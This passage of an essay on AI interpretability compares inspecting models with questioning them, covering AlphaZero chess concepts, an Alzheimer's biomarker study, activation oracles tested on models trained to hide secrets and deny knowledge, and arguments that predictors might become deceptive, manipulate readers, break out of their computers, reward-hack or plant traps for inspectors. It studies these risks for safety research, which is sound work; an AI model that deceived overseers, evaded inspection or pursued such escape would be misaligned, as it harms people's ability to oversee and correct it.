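3. They looked for a list of numbers v, the concept vector, that gives the chosen line a higher score than the weaker lines.
4. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples.
5. They discarded concepts that human games could explain just as well.

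The third step is an optimization problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every move t

Here z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a weaker one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the numbers in v, so minimising it favours vectors that are mostly zeros. Suppose a position had only three activations, with (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 1, 1) on the weaker one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would give them scores of 5 and 1, which suggests that the second number is related to the reason for the choice. (As printed, the condition would also allow a vector of nothing but zeros, so a working version must demand some minimum gap.)

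For the fourth step, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions, a requirement that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. Within 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

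In the fifth step, they measured how well they could rebuild each concept vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Only 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

Schut and colleagues also report that AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than human games in two of the network's late layers, for example 8,269 against 7,857 in layer 19. They take this as a sign that the program has concepts beyond human play. But both sets of games went through AlphaZero's own network, which may represent its own kind of game in more detail.

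Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
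| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with the larger error, the average gain would still be clearly above zero.

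A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, with its solutions, might have improved as much. The experiment with AI students did include this comparison, and random positions helped much less. But students who learned from a concept's examples also got better at random positions, so part of the benefit was general. The grandmasters may likewise have improved partly by learning to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it.

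In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn move exposes Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, and afterwards solved two of four new ones. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles had in common and offered only a tentative description of the concept, so the grandmaster may have learned a skill that nobody can yet describe precisely.

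This suggests that people can learn from a system with some alien concepts, as Olah hoped. It also shows that a microscope can work on a system trained by reinforcement learning. Filan knew of nothing that Go players had learned from looking inside their programs, but chess players may now have learned something this way. The method mixed microscope and oracle, though. The researchers used AlphaZero's activations to choose which of its moves to show the grandmasters. The grandmasters studied those moves, which are AlphaZero's answers, and never looked inside it. Without a control group, it is hard to say how much the microscope contributed.

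Outsiders would also find the work hard to repeat. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Byrnes used the cause of Alzheimer's disease as an example of what people would want to learn from a microscope AI. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a modest first step in this direction.

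The model, Pleiades, came from another company, Prima Mente. It has seven billion parameters, and Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, including chemical marks called methylation. Prima Mente then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades' representations of DNA fragments in blood. The classifier's data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

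Goodfire began with probes. They showed that the last layer of Pleiades accurately represents how long each fragment is and how much methylation it has, but contains less about where in the genome it comes from. This did not reveal which information the classifier used, so Goodfire turned to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts without human labels. In its basic form, it works like this:

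1. Record the activations h of the original model on many inputs.
2. Convert each h into a much longer list of numbers, f = TopK(Eh + b). TopK keeps the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
3. Try to rebuild the original activations from this list, ĥ = Df + c.
4. Adjust E, D, b and c to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Look at the inputs that produce a large value for one of the numbers in f, and try to name what they have in common.

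The numbers in f are called features. Because only a few can be active at once, researchers hope each will stand for a single concept. But the loss rewards accurate rebuilding and does not guarantee that a person will recognise the features.

Goodfire next estimated how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in each feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

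To test the idea outside the model, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gives 2,478 candidates, and kept the eleven that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the data. It then tried the result on 25 people from a different cohort, alongside similar classifiers based on other kinds of information:

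| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so random guessing would score 0.5. Goodfire also tried its final classifier, apparently the one that combines all three kinds of information, on a Parkinson's disease dataset. It scored only 0.51, so it may be picking up something specific to Alzheimer's.

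Fragment length looks like the best single source of information, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to confirm this with only 25 people. Goodfire also warns that inspecting a model shows what drives its predictions, not whether this reflects the disease. Fragment length might instead reflect a difference in how the samples were collected.

The 25 people were independent of the training data, but the test was Goodfire's own, and the company says validation in larger cohorts is under way. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades can identify which brain and immune cells fragments come from, but this ability does not confirm the finding about length. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a bold claim for a pilot study. The same page reports that another project predicts which genetic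 variants cause disease, with state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 variants. Accurate predictions are a success for an oracle, but they don't by themselves show that people have learned anything new about genetics.

Pleiades is a good case for the microscope because it produces DNA sequences, so nobody can just ask it what it knows. But the finding depended on a classifier that Prima Mente had trained to answer the question of who has Alzheimer's. Pretraining alone had given Pleiades a representation of fragment length but no training signal to connect it with the disease. This supports Ofer's view that useful knowledge in a microscope can come from training for good answers.

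### From readable code to questions and answers

Goodfire describes its method as "hypothesis triage", a way of choosing which ideas to test first. This is a much smaller aim than Olah's. He hoped to translate a whole network faithfully into readable code, and was willing to inspect every neuron to do it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credits him with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all of a network's pieces. Six years after Olah's forecast, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) still called activations "notoriously difficult to understand". Its method lets people ask about one set of activations at a time and doesn't try to translate the network.

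evhub had foreseen something like this. He thought that Olah's curve declines at the far end only because it assumes a human overseer, and that an overseer with AI help might keep up with more capable models.

Karvonen and colleagues built on a method called LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains one language model, here called the reading model, to answer questions about the activations of another, the target model. The reading model is a copy of the target with a small number of extra trained parameters. Using it takes four steps:

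1. Run the target model on a text and record some of its activations.
2. Write a question for the reading model, with one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Inject the activations at the placeholders, after the reading model's second layer.
4. Let the reading model answer in words.

The injection follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded activation and h is what the reading model already had at the placeholder. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources have a similar influence.

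Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the target's hidden instructions, such as what tone it was told to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the reading model was given only the activations on a passage and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after it. Any text can supply examples of this kind, so they are practically unlimited.

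Karvonen and colleagues tested the result on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these had been trained to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Others tailored their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it, or followed coded instructions without revealing them. The reading models had been trained only on versions of these models without the secrets. They named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

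This is clear progress, and training on a wider mix of tasks usually improved the results. But an investigator who relied on the reading model to identify the Taboo word would be wrong about four times out of five.

### The reading model has an incentive too

A reading model is itself an oracle, because people ask it questions and developers have to train it to give good answers. A microscope that uses one therefore does need an incentive for useful answers, and that incentive applies to the reading model. Gurkenglas's contrast still holds for the target, but not for the whole system. Byrnes wanted people to build the interface themselves so that training would not shape what it displays, but training shapes every sentence a reading model produces.

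Karvonen and colleagues train the reading model on correct answers taken from existing texts and datasets, so it can't raise its score by influencing anyone. Its incentive is therefore closer to that of pretraining than to a chatbot's reward for pleasing users. Developers could lose this advantage if they later rewarded the model for explanations that investigators found convincing.

Even with fixed answers, a reading model can learn the wrong method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem it calls text inversion, in which the reading model reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from only that text. If the text is a film review, the reading model may reconstruct the review and judge for itself whether it was positive. The answer will usually be right, and the training loss will be low. But suppose the target has processed a faked recording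 from the vault, and its activations represent the theft. A reading model that inverts text would reconstruct the description of the footage, find a diamond in it and report that the diamond is safe.

This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, now applied to the reading model. The planted secrets partly test for it, since nobody could recover them from the prompt alone, and the reading models succeeded some of the time. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several partial remedies: better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, training on text that the target itself produced, and a stronger injection.

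A reading model may also fail to report information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the information in an activation from the reading model's ability to report it, and studies fine-tuned reading models with blind spots for particular concepts. When a reading model reports no sign of deception, the target may have none, or the reading model may be unable to report it.

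Users also cannot rely on a reading model to say when it is unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which a model's written confidence barely predicted whether its answer was correct, although a simple probe on its hidden states could predict this. Written confidence was similarly unreliable in the paper's own tests of reading models.

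The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a reading model to find out whether another model believes it is being tested or is in real use. Because a reading model may favour whichever option comes last, the researchers ask about both "evaluation or deployment" and "deployment or evaluation", then average the results. Suppose positive numbers mean "evaluation", the activations alone would give 0.2, and the order shifts the result by 1 towards the last option. The two questions would give −0.8 and 1.2, which point to opposite conclusions, but their average is the correct 0.2. Averaging removes this order bias, but not a preference for "evaluation" that is the same in both orders.

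Another worry is that a copy of the target, trained to read its activations, might share any unwanted goals the target has. In the tests with planted secrets, the copy came from a version without the secret, so it had no reason to hide anything. If a model acquired unwanted goals during pretraining, however, no such clean version would exist. Developers could use an unrelated model instead, but it would first have to learn to interpret activations from a network unlike its own.

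### Checking answers by changing the model

People don't have to trust the reading model, because they can test its answers on the target. If a reading model's answer is that the target represents Canberra as Australia's capital, researchers can replace the relevant activations with those from a similar sentence about New Zealand. If the target then outputs "Wellington", they have probably found the right activations. If nothing changes, either the answer was wrong or the target doesn't use that information here. People can't test an ordinary oracle this way when its answer concerns something they can't observe.

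This is an advantage only when the answers are specific enough to yield a prediction. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test of published reading models on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An answer such as "the model is considering how to respond" fits almost any result.

Interventions also take some skill. Karvonen and colleagues compared their reading models with an auditing method that adds a vector to the target's activations and observes how its output changes. Investigators have to tune the vector's strength for each task, over about 100 trial runs. A vector that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong may make the target produce nonsense, which is little evidence of its normal behaviour. In that comparison, asking the reading model a question worked about as well for identifying the subject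 of a model's fine-tuning.

The tests with planted secrets measure how often a reading model's answers are right, but not how many of its wrong answers an intervention would have caught, which matters most for this reply. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes another safeguard, which is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree often enough. This reduces invented answers, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the reading model makes every time.

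Even if interventions worked perfectly, they would test only the reading model's statements and couldn't reveal what it leaves out. They would also show only what the target model represents. Changing the activations of Pleiades can't establish whether fragment length is actually related to Alzheimer's in patients.

### Comparing inspection with simply asking

Reading a model's activations has to reveal more than a well-chosen question would. Karvonen and colleagues' reading models matched or beat the best method without access to activations on two of the three kinds of secret, but asking did better on the third. The best such method was simply to have the target model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The target models had learned to keep their secrets in conversation, but a slightly unusual prompt was often enough to reveal them.

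The fictional vaults would allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers know what information the model has. One team could question the model in any way it liked, including with solved examples, unusual prompts or further training. A second team could use only the model's activations. Both teams would have the same time, computing power and labelled examples. The examples would all come from vaults with genuine footage, and the teams would then have to find thefts where the footage had been faked.

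The second team would also need two controls. One is a reading model that receives the description of the footage as text and no activations. If it does equally well, the activations contributed nothing. The other is a target that was never trained on the scale's logs and so has no information about the hidden thefts. Any thefts the team finds in this target are guesses, and the team needs to count them because a reading model that always reports a theft would otherwise look excellent.

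A similar test would work for chess. One group of grandmasters would study puzzles that researchers had selected with concept vectors. Another would study equally difficult puzzles selected from AlphaZero's moves alone, for example because strong players usually get them wrong. Both groups would see AlphaZero's solutions, so any difference would come from using concept vectors to select the puzzles. If the first group then solved 47% of new puzzles and the second 35%, the researchers would need about 260 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating each answer as independent. If each player attempted twelve puzzles, each group would need 22 players, so the study would have to include grandmasters who have never been world champion.

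## Whether training on prediction alone can produce goals

The tests with vaults and chess puzzles measure how much people can learn from a model that has no reason to mislead them. A model with goals might have such a reason, whether people question it or inspect it. Olah claims that agents trained by reinforcement learning carry a wider range of risks, which could be true even if training on prediction has its own risks.

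People have suggested three ways a predictor could become dangerous. Training might produce a model that plans, because planning helps it predict, and the planning might come to serve some other aim. A model of human text might act out the aims of the people and characters it has learned to imitate. A predictor's outputs, or even its parameters, might mislead the people who study them.

### When planning helps prediction

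*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a model that itself searches for good outputs or plans, and how that model's objective might differ from the one its developers chose. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it earns the same reward either way. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

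Why would training produce a search at all? Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when situations vary so much that training can't prepare a separate response to each. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has a total budget of P bits. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the model runs, and divides the rest among N kinds of situation. Each situation then receives

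(P − f(x)) / N + x

With an invented budget of P = 1,000 and a cost of f(x) = 10x², the best choices are:

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits without any search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The search hardly helps with 20 kinds of situation, but with 200 it doubles the total, and the best result comes from using the whole training budget on it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. That fits language badly, because the same grammar and facts help with millions of passages.

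Their other arguments apply more directly to language. A general method for solving mazes takes less information to describe than a long list of turns, so a preference for simple models can favour search. Predicting people may require something like human judgement, and a model that can reason about other people's plans might use the same machinery to make its own. This argument about predicting people applies to language models even when the subject isn't human behaviour, because people wrote most of the text they learn from.

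Training may also not produce a search procedure, because gradient descent improves a model in small steps and a partial procedure may be no better than none. A model that has to produce its output quickly also has little time to search. Storing intermediate results helps, and language models can do this by writing out their reasoning. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems contained no dangerous optimizers, but thought future ones might.

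Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does a modest kind of planning. When writing a rhyming couplet, it often represents possible rhyming words before it begins the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model ended the line differently. Claude had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning. But it quite plausibly did, because a model can predict a poem better if it works out how the line will end.

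### From planning to a goal

Planning to end a line with a particular word is not in itself a goal about the outside world, and neither is a chess predictor's search for strong moves. The argument that such models are dangerous therefore depends on the further premise that the search will come to serve some larger aim.

*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, defends this premise. The post uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective by any available means, which could include manipulating its readers or hacking its own computer. It assumes the most favourable training conditions, in which the dataset is fixed and nobody acts on the model's outputs. Such a model would never practise manipulation in training, but a sufficiently general one would know that its predictions influence events once people use them.

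The author thinks a capable predictor would probably act on this knowledge. It already makes thousands of small decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run, and training has tuned them all to improve its predictions. Once it could also get more computing power by breaking out of its computer, doing so would be the natural way to generalise. The author expects this by default but doesn't claim to be certain.

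A commenter objected that developers fit predictors to past observations, which no prediction can change. In the commenter's notation, L_m(μ) is the expected loss of predictor μ in a world that has reacted to predictor m. Training changes μ while m stays fixed, so it gives no credit for a world that has become easier to predict. The commenter proposed that what training really reduces is closer to

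L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_k L_μ(k)

This is the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss any predictor k could have had in the same world. In the bank example, it equals the accuracy penalty Boeken and colleagues proposed, which is 0.070 for a forecast of 0.04 and zero for the self-consistent 0.5. Calming the depositors does not improve the predictor's score, because every possible rival benefits equally.

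The author replied that a predictor could also bring L* to zero by making the world so random that nobody could predict it. The commenter answered that training would move away from such a state, because if a predictor had made the world almost random, the next update would reward it for predicting the little order that remained, not for adding more randomness.

They also disagreed about deception during training. The author suggested that a model with its own aims would predict honestly until training was over, so training would not favour a harmless model over it. The commenter replied that the same could be said of a model that predicts well in training and afterwards produces only error messages. Fitting the data is no reason to expect either model. Gradient descent would also have to build the deceptive model gradually, and an early version would sometimes misjudge whether it was still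 in training. If it lowered the probability of the right word from 0.6 to 0.5 once in every thousand words, its average loss would rise by about 0.0002. That increase is tiny, but each such mistake would lead to an update against the behaviour.

The commenter has the stronger argument about gradual change. The author has shown that a predictor must manage its own computation well, but not that it would treat the rest of the world as a means to better predictions. The objection is weaker against an aim that never affects the model's outputs during training, because the gradient would not correct it. Something would still have to produce that aim in the first place.

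Training could produce an unintended goal if it favors simple models and some simple aim takes less information to specify than the intended one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that prediction is unusually safe in this respect. A model that understands the world needs very little extra information to specify the goal of predicting the next word. The goal of satisfying human preferences would require either a description of those preferences or a way of locating them in the model's world model. A deceptive model with a simple aim could work out what its trainers want when it needs to, so it has a large simplicity advantage over a model that must store a complicated goal, but a much smaller one over a predictor. Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for caring about anything beyond the current prediction, and at first it gives the model little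 reason to learn about its own situation. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues consider prediction the easiest case they know of for getting a model to pursue the intended objective.

Their argument has a weak point, which they discuss at length. A predictor also has to represent how its data was collected, and there are many ways to extend that process to new cases. They worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a compact substitute, since a model with that aim could infer the rest. Keeping the data collection as simple as possible might reduce this risk. They also note that a predictor might search for a program to help with a hard prediction and find one with aims of its own. An aligned agent would try to avoid running such a program, but a pure predictor would have no reason to. This is all theoretical, and nobody in this debate has measured how much information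 either kind of model would need.

### Predicting characters who have goals

A model can produce text that serves a goal without having goals of its own. To continue a blackmailer's letter well, it has to represent what the blackmailer wants and which threats might work, so sampling the continuation produces a competent blackmail letter. Given a different opening, the same model would write as the victim or the police.

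Hubinger and colleagues worry most about cases where the character is an AI. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by claiming that "an AI writer" had written it. They expect models to predict AI authors more often as AI systems write more of the internet and do better work. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

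The danger is greatest when people ask for something beyond ordinary human ability. Suppose someone prompts a model with the title page of a complete solution to AI alignment, dated next year. A good predictor's output depends on who could have written such a document. Say there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will find a solution by then, and a 1 in 40,000 chance that a deceptive AI will publish a convincing fake. With these invented numbers, if such a document exists, there is a 20% chance that it is the fake. If people had an even chance of writing the document themselves, that figure would fall to about 0.005%.

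This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one shouldn't trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence either. They propose asking the model to predict what people would write in a world without such systems, and labeling the training data with dates and sources so that a prompt can specify that world more exactly. But this limits the model to work that some conceivable person could do. They also admit that if nobody takes such precautions, the method is safe only where dangerous AI systems were already unlikely.

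A microscope largely avoids the problem, because nobody needs to sample what the character would write. But the problem still makes inspection harder, because a model that predicts schemers well must contain a detailed representation of scheming. Researchers who find that representation can't conclude from it that the model itself is scheming.

### What texts about AI do to a model

If models imitate characters, then stories and articles about dangerous AI might teach them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on about 550 billion tokens each. The training data differed mainly in the texts about AI.

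The baseline learned from ordinary web text and other standard data. For the filtered version, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Two other versions learned from the ordinary data plus roughly 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. For one version, these documents showed AIs taking misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, and for the other, aligned actions.

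The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The misaligned option always offered something useful for many different aims, such as more resources or protection from being shut down. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The base models chose the misaligned option this often:

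| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

These results come from pretraining, without any reward for good behaviour. They show that prediction alone can give a model quite different dispositions when it plays an AI assistant, depending on the text it was trained on.

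These results are weaker evidence that ordinary text makes models dangerous. Guessing would give 50%, so the baseline was fairly close to having no preference. The misaligned examples moved it only to about 50% and had no effect on the held-back scenarios. The aligned examples had a much larger effect, which is encouraging for developers. Tice and colleagues suggest that they worked better than filtering partly because the documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered training data hardly ever showed an AI facing such a choice.

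The test also provides little evidence about goals in the stronger sense, because each scenario was a single question and the model didn't have to pursue anything over several steps. Tice and colleagues say they measured propensities, not the ability to carry anything out, and that their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools. Training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points. The simplest interpretation is that the documents changed the model's representation of how AI assistants behave. It is still unknown whether a more capable model would act on that representation over a long task.

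The differences persisted after all four versions went through the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version with aligned examples chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Surprisingly, the version with misaligned examples also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues think that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later.

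Developers may be able to use this method without restarting training. Adding aligned examples only in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. The versions with aligned examples scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability.

### What reward adds

None of these models went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which is now common, so the experiment can't show whether reward is more dangerous than prediction. Hubinger and colleagues explain how reward might be more dangerous. A pretrained model has to predict every kind of writer, but it no longer needs that range once developers reward it only for being helpful. Training might keep the part that models how a helpful agent chooses its actions, discard the rest, and use that part to choose the model's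 own outputs, which would turn a process for predicting agents into an agent.

Reward might also do something much milder and only change which character the model predicts. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. In theory, the best model under such a penalty gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before reinforcement learning, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a model gives a rude reply 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the polite reply earns 1 point while the rude one earns nothing. With β = 1, the polite reply rises to about 23%. With β = 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to its pretraining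 only if it is strong enough.

The formula also describes only the probabilities, not what produces them. A model that predicts a helpful assistant, one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful, and an agent seeking reward could all give the same answers in training. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a rewarded model remains a predictor. Mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning might help, since the model would still need its full range of predictions.

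A finding that Tice and colleagues mention makes the boundary between prediction and reward less clear. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a well-behaved model can become broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, an effect called emergent misalignment. This training needs no reward and can use the same loss as pretraining, on examples that somebody has chosen. But the models had already been through post-training, so earlier rewards may have contributed.

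In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training. They linked it to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without properly doing the task. In this case the cause is reinforcement learning, because it rewards the model for cheating.

Both findings make sense if a model infers its own character from what training makes it do. A character who slips security flaws into other people's code, or cheats whenever possible, is likely to behave badly elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the danger comes from combining pretraining, which supplies the characters, with later training, which selects one, perhaps without anybody intending it. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that rewards for pleasing evaluators amplify the human drives a model picks up from text. Tice and colleagues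 also found that their aligned documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

### Predictions and parameters that mislead people

Steven Byrnes's post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which he labelled as brainstorming, describes a danger that doesn't depend on reward or on imitating a malicious character. Suppose a system is trained to fill in the hidden parts of data files, and its environment reacts to its outputs. If the system's world model comes to include those reactions, it might begin to give manipulative answers instead of plain predictions.

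A commenter on Byrnes's post made much the same argument about gradients. If the system outputs "Help I'm stuck in a GPU Factory" when it should be predicting a missing word, its accuracy falls, and training discourages whatever led to the message, even if the message might make later predictions easier.

Byrnes answered that even a system rewarded only for its next prediction has to think further ahead. For example, someone who predicts the next image on a television screen by realising that a commercial break is starting has, in effect, also predicted the next few minutes. Byrnes seems to have worried that a system that predicts this far ahead might favour predictions that its own outputs would make come true.

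This can't help a model in ordinary pretraining, because the commercials come next regardless of what the model predicts. It could help when a model's outputs become its next inputs, as they do when a chatbot writes a paragraph. The chatbot's parameters don't change while it writes, so any harmful habit would have to come from earlier training. If developers then train on the results, or keep the models that did best, they create the kind of outer selection that led learners to manipulate their environment in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

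Ofer also argued that a computer could be dangerous during training even if it was not connected to anything. It might manipulate researchers when they looked at its parameters. A very capable system might find a way to affect the world through its own hardware, or to coordinate with distant agents by reasoning about what they would do. He also mentioned harm to minds that the computer might simulate, which would wrong those minds but not endanger people outside. He suggested that such computers might even be more dangerous than an agent with robot arms, because an agent's faults would probably show while it was still small and fairly weak.

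This last point is a real objection to Olah's comparison, which is about how many things can go wrong, not how soon people would notice. But most of the threats on Ofer's list require a system that already has aims and understands its situation very well, and so do the traps Byrnes imagined on the hard drive in his underground bunker. To plant such a trap, a model would have to know who was going to inspect it and with which tools, and then write the trap into its own parameters, which gradient descent controls. Nothing in pretraining rewards this, so the scenario is open to all the doubts about how a predictor would acquire aims.

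Inspecting models can select for flaws that the inspection tools miss, even if no model is scheming. Suppose developers train 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous flaw, and their tools catch nine of the ten. If the developers discard those nine, only one of the remaining 91 models is flawed. This is a great improvement, but the remaining flaw is one that the tools miss. Training the flagged models until the warning disappears could be worse, since all ten flawed models might then pass. Developers who inspect models for danger should therefore keep some of their tools out of the training process.

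### How far Olah's comparison holds

The case for Olah's view is strongest for a model trained only on a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning directly strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including cheating, and an agent can do damage while it learns. Pretraining has no comparable signal, and the best arguments that it would produce a scheming planner anyway depend on unmeasured assumptions about which models are simplest. So it is reasonable to think a base model carries fewer risks than the same model after extensive reinforcement learning.

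But training a model with a prediction loss doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The pretraining experiment shows that text alone can shape how a model behaves as an AI assistant, and emergent misalignment shows that a small set of badly chosen examples can too. These dangers mostly affect oracles, which have to speak as some character. A microscope made from a base model avoids them if nobody acts on its outputs, but one made from a chatbot keeps whatever post-training added.

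A more direct test would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text. Researchers could make three copies of a base model. They would train the first by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, the second to predict the first copy's successful transcripts, and the third to predict the same amount of ordinary text. They would then give all three copies new tasks in which a model could also gather extra resources or avoid being switched off, though neither would help with the task.

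If only the first copy did so, Olah's comparison would have much better support. If the second did so just as often, the danger would come from what the transcripts record, and training a model to predict them would be no safer than training it to earn the reward. If even the third did so under many prompts that called for very different characters, that would be a strong sign that prediction alone had given the model a goal of its own.

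Another experiment could test for steering. Researchers would give a base model passages in which a wrong prediction now makes the following text easier to predict, as in the problem with two random numbers that Krueger and colleagues used. The model's prediction would affect what came next in only half the trials, and the prompt would make clear which ones. An honest predictor should be equally accurate on the current word in both halves. If larger base models made more of these mistakes when their predictions had an effect, and kept making them whichever character the text called for, that would seriously weaken the argument that fixed training data protects against manipulation.
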